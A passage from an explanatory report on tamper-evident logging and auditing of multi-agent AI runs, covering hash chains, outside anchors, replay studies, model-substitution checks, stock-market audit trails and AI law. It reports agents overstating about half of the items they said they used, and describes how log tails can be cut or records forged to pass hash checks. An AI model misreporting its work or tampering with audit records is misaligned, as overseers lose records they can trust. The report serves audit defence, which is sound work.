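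A log cannot establish why a model acted. If M writes "releasing because the tests passed", the log proves only that M wrote that sentence. Khan's check, described earlier, found that agents overstated about half of the items they listed as used. To find out whether T's report affected M's decision, an investigator needs a counterfactual replay.

### Hash chains and the missing tail

The usual protection against alteration is a hash chain. Each record gets a hash, and this code depends on the previous record's code as well as on the record's own content. Real hashes are very long numbers, but a toy version shows the principle. Give the content of each record a number, add ten times the previous code, divide by 97 and keep the remainder:

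| Record | Content number | Sum | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. M assigns the tests and the cleanup | 12 | 10 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2. T loads version 1 | 45 | 10 × 12 + 45 = 165 | 68 |
| 3. E saves version 2 | 31 | 10 × 68 + 31 = 711 | 32 |
| 4. M releases version 2 | 88 | 10 × 32 + 88 = 408 | 20 |

If someone changes record 2 to "T loads version 2", its content number becomes 46 and its code should be 69. The log still has 68, so the change is obvious. A more careful forger would recompute the codes from record 2 onward as 69, 42 and 23, and the altered log would pass.

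Removing the end of the log is even easier. Without record 4, the codes 12, 68 and 32 are still correct, and the log looks like one from a run that stopped before the release. A hash chain alone can't reveal that records are missing from the end, because a valid chain stays valid when its last records are removed.

The remedy is for an outsider to keep a copy of the latest code, called an anchor. If the outsider holds 20, neither the forged log ending in 23 nor the shortened one ending in 32 will match. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorization system for agents, acknowledges that only an outside anchor can expose a privileged user who rewrites the entire log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists trusted timestamps, public logs and blockchains as possible anchors. It adds that outsiders must still trust the operator if the log is under the operator's control.

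Anchors protect only the records that came before them. A company that sends out the latest code every ten minutes can still delete up to ten minutes of records from the end of the log without being detected.

A chain also preserves the order in which the recorder wrote the entries, which may not be the order of events. If news of E's save takes a minute to reach the recorder, its entry may come after the one for M's release, and the chain then preserves the wrong order. The event-sourced logs described earlier avoid this only for changes that go through the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder designed to store information about concurrency along with the sequence, but the design does not guarantee that all events reach the recorder.

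### The settlement audit of October 2026

*Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the anchor matters. It uses a simulated world where agents move between grid cells and share objects. In each round, all agents see the same frozen state and each propose an action, and the software settles which proposals succeed.

A journal stores the initial state and every change. A separate program checks the journal by applying the recorded changes without calling any model. It verifies the sequence numbers and the hash chain, and compares the rebuilt states with saved checkpoints. In 12 scripted runs with 144 rounds, the rebuilt states matched all 156 checkpoints.

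The researchers then deleted, duplicated, swapped and modified records, and cut off the ends of journals. With a separately kept final record, replay rejected all 1,332 corrupted journals. Without that record, replay accepted all 144 journals that had been cut off after a complete round. In 12 further cases, the researchers changed descriptive data and recomputed the hashes. All 12 passed the internal checks but failed when checked against the original anchors.

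This is strong evidence that replay detects tampering when an anchor exists, but the researchers point out that replay shows only consistency, so a journal that was false from the start would replay perfectly. The journal also leaves out the models' internal state, so an auditor couldn't use it to check whether a model produced a recorded reply.

The paper also examines rules that make arrival order irrelevant, so an auditor would not have to reconstruct it. The researchers tested five rules on eight situations with six agents each, using all 720 orders of the proposals, for 28,800 trials. Under the rule that accepts proposals one at a time, the same proposals led to up to six different final arrangements. The other four rules consider all proposals together, and each gave one arrangement per situation regardless of order.

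In a longer test, six agents had to pass through a doorway and reach their goals within 24 rounds:

| Rule when agents want the same cell | Agents that finished | Arrival order matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reject all of them | 31.25% | No |
| Accept proposals one at a time | 89.58% | Yes |
| Fixed priorities | 91.67% | No |
| Random priorities | 90.28% | No |
| Rotating priorities | 88.89% | No |

When every conflicting proposal was rejected, 31.25% of agents finished, compared with 90.28% when random priorities decided who went first. Two agents whose proposals are both rejected stay where they are and can block each other again in the next round. In another task, where four agents had to visit a shared center and return, none finished under the rejection rule and all finished under the other rules.

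Random priorities don't have to make an audit harder. The software stores the priorities, which it draws before reading the order of arrival, so an auditor can check that the right agent won. A race between T and E leaves no record of why one came first.

The agents in these tests followed simple scripts, whereas a language model might take a detour after a rejection instead of trying again. Chen and colleagues also examined 5,379 proposals from language models in archived runs and found no valid conflict over a cell, so the choice of rule would have made no difference there. The 31.25% therefore shows a risk of one rule in a crowded space and is not an estimate for ordinary agent systems.

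### When the only witness is the software under audit

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Hearsay* whether a hash chain guarantees that a record is true. They added one to the programming agent aider and altered the software to write false records during the run. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification.

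None of the 16 agent frameworks examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. The best three kept append-only logs, but each framework wrote its own log.

Records can also have gaps without dishonesty. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the unmodified research agent SWE-agent saved records that looked complete but omitted some of the model's tool calls. When the model sent several calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

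Careful reading often misses subtle changes to a record. Dai and colleagues made one such change to each of 115 records. One model flagged 49% of the altered records as altered, along with 5% of the clean ones. A majority of human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

The researchers got far better results by having a second writer keep a separate ledger of everything that passed between the agent software and the model, then comparing that ledger with the agent's record in both directions. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Each alteration removed, changed or added an entry, but none swapped two entries, so the result doesn't show how well a second writer would catch entries in the wrong order.

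Zhao proves that if only the audited company writes the records and it can omit actions, no sound procedure can confirm that all its actions followed the policy. Adding signatures to the same log doesn't change this. For M's release, a second writer could be the service that stores the folder or the tool that publishes new versions, as long as a different team or company runs it.

### Several companies, each with its own log

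Suppose T belongs to a testing firm, a cloud company runs the folder, and M belongs to the software's publisher. Even if each log is complete and protected, the auditor still has to work out how entries in different logs relate. A valid hash chain fixes the order of entries within one log, but it doesn't show whether T's third entry came before or after the cloud company's fifth.

In Zhao's email example, the authorization server logged an approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged sending the email at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logged its delivery at 10:02:15. If the server's clock had been five seconds fast, the logs would show the email going out before the approval. But the agent's entry contains the approval's number, which the agent couldn't have obtained before the server issued it. If the entry is genuine, that number establishes the order without relying on any clock.

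An auditor can also use shared numbers to find missing entries. In another part of the example, the gateway delivered four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have sent the unlogged email outside its normal path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Without another record, the auditor can't tell which of these happened.

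Companies could also link their hash chains. When T sends "passed", the message could include the latest code from the testing firm's log, and the publisher could store it. The firm then couldn't remove or alter earlier records without contradicting the publisher's copy of the code, and the auditor would know that those records existed before M received the report. This doesn't help if the firm never logged an event, or if the two companies agree to falsify their records.

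### Checking that the stated model wrote the reply

A record may name one model as the source of M's decision when the provider ran a cheaper version. Such mismatches also happen by accident. When Kimi K2's developer compared companies that served the model, some companies' tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference version.

The obvious check is to send the recorded prompt to a trusted copy of the model and compare the replies. Rounding differences make honest replies diverge, as explained earlier, so a mismatch proves little. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measure how large each disagreement is instead. For every position in the recorded reply:

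1. The auditor gives a trusted copy of the model the prompt and the recorded reply up to that point, and gets a score z for each possible next token.
2. The auditor uses the recorded seed to reproduce the random noise g that the provider's sampler added.
3. With τ as the temperature, the auditor finds the token with the highest total, z + τg, and subtracts the total of the recorded token.

The difference is zero if the tokens match. Suppose "retest" has a total of 5.32 and "release" has 5.30. If the record contains "release", the difference is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If the record contains a token with a total of 1.20, the difference is 4.12, which rounding is very unlikely to explain.

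More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest providers and the auditor. The differences, averaged over 300 tokens, almost perfectly separated honest replies from those of a model that the provider had compressed to 4-bit numbers to save money. Smaller changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 remained hard to detect for one of the three models when the provider and the auditor used different processors. Cryptographic proofs would give a firmer guarantee, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 44 minutes per token.

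DiFR is therefore good at showing that a provider consistently ran the wrong model. It is less good at showing that someone changed one word in M's decision, since a single token rarely provides enough evidence. It might also help detect messages recorded in the wrong order, though nobody appears to have tested this. If the record shows M reading "cleanup done" before "passed" when M actually read "passed" first, the auditor would compute scores from the wrong prompt, and the recorded reply might match them poorly.

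The auditor also needs the model's weights and the seed, although for open-weight models a temperature of zero makes the seed unnecessary. Outsiders don't have the weights of models such as Claude or GPT-6, so only the provider, or an auditor it gives access to, could run the check.

### How stock markets learned to order events

Financial regulators have faced the problem of separate logs on a much larger scale. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, major US share indexes fell about 5% in five minutes and soon recovered. Some shares that normally cost $30 or more sold for a penny.

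The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash of May 6, 2010. Their final report came out on September 30, nearly five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

The SEC explained in the Federal Register (2012) that its staff tried to rebuild the lists of waiting orders for thousands of stocks from the logs of different exchanges and brokers. They could link the data well enough to follow trading in a particular stock, but they couldn't rebuild the lists accurately, mainly because they couldn't identify duplicate orders or put events from different sources in sequence.

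Incomplete records were another problem. In the main audit trail of the time, one broker might report sending an order to another, while the second didn't report receiving it. About 0.5% of each day's events stayed unmatched in a three-month sample, and the rate over a longer period was more than twice as high. Neither firm had to correct such mismatches.

The SEC responded with Rule 613, which led to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of orders from all US exchanges and brokers. Exchanges synchronize their clocks to within 100 microseconds of official US time, and most brokers' systems are synchronized to within 50 milliseconds. Firms also attach identifiers to each order, and the database links these into a chain from the first order to the final trade. The links work like the parent IDs in a distributed trace.

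The EU's clock rules, known as RTS 25, were stricter for fast traders, who had to keep their clocks accurate to within 100 microseconds and record timestamps in steps of one microsecond. According to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*, a new regulation replaced RTS 25 on March 2, 2026. The European Commission kept the accuracy limit but reduced the timestamp steps to 0.1 microseconds. Clocks used for telephone trading only have to be accurate to one second.

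If two of these clocks can each be off by 100 microseconds in either direction, they can differ by 200, so their timestamps can't establish the order of events less than 200 microseconds apart. Two US brokers' clocks can differ by 100 milliseconds, which is still short compared with most agents' steps.

The EU rules also require firms to be able to identify the exact point in their systems where they apply timestamps, and to show that this point stays the same. The same requirement would suit agent logs because it would settle whether a message counts as received when it reaches the machine or when it enters a prompt.

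The precedent also shows that such a system can cost much more than expected. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) notes that the system was not fully in place until July 2024, 14 years after the crash. The SEC had estimated annual costs of about $56 million, but the initial 2025 budget was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million.

### What the law requires

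Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include hiring, education and access to essential services. The requirement was to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it now applies from December 2, 2027 for these uses and from August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

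Article 12 doesn't require logs to preserve causal order or support replay. It specifies times only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must record when each use starts and ends. A company could comply with timestamped entries from each agent that don't establish whether T loaded the files before E saved. Zhao also criticizes the article for not naming the records or writers needed to settle a particular claim. Technical standards for logging are nearly complete and may add detail.

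Two US state laws apply to companies that develop the most capable models, not to businesses that use agents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires causally ordered or replayable logs of agent runs, and an ordinary software fault such as M's release would not normally count as a critical incident.

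The deadlines could still expose poor records. Regulators took 12 days to produce preliminary findings on the flash crash. A developer with 72 hours to report a serious incident involving many concurrent agents could describe the harm, but might be unable to explain the sequence of events unless its systems had recorded it.

A draft technical standard for agent identity, which Zhao discusses, goes further in one respect by requiring tamper-evident audit records. But its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. As a draft, it also creates no legal duty.

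### Privacy, secrecy and how long to keep records

A recording complete enough for replay contains every prompt, and prompts can include customers' messages, medical details, passwords and unreleased code. Adding detail so that an auditor can reconstruct more also lets a thief or a curious employee read more.

Encryption and selective deletion ease this conflict. *Agent Flight Recorder*'s design encrypts the content of every event by default and lets the operator disclose individual events to an auditor. *aiAuthZ* computes its hash chain from codes for the content, not from the encrypted content. The operator can therefore erase old content without invalidating the chain, and the log still shows that each decision took place and how it ended.

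Erasure makes replay impossible. An auditor could still establish that M read a report from T before the release, but not what the report said. Codes can also leak short, predictable content such as phone numbers, because someone could compute the code for every possible number and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to the content before computing the code prevents this.

The Consolidated Audit Trail has also reduced the personal data it holds. The SEC let the trail's operators stop collecting social security numbers in 2020 and the names and addresses of US individuals in 2025, and in January 2026 it allowed them to delete the customer details they already had. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's orders across brokers, but they have to ask the brokers for the customer's name. Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026) reports a further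 change in March to reduce costs.

A system may delete its records before an investigator needs them. The AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, while Claude Code deletes workers' transcripts after 30 days by default. If users report a fault in version 2 after two months, the transcripts that would show when T loaded the files may already be gone.

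Trade secrets are another obstacle. A company may not want an auditor to read its agents' instructions, and a model provider won't share the weights needed for a DiFR check. An auditor working on the provider's premises could run the check and report only the result, but outsiders would then have to trust that auditor.

A record of the order of events takes up little space and is usually less sensitive than the content. To establish that T tested version 1 and M released version 2, an auditor needs the identity of each agent, the versions it read and wrote, the links between messages, and the approvals, but not the text of any prompt. A company could keep these entries for years with an outside anchor and delete the full prompts after a few months. It could no longer replay old runs, but an auditor could still tell whether a race had occurred.
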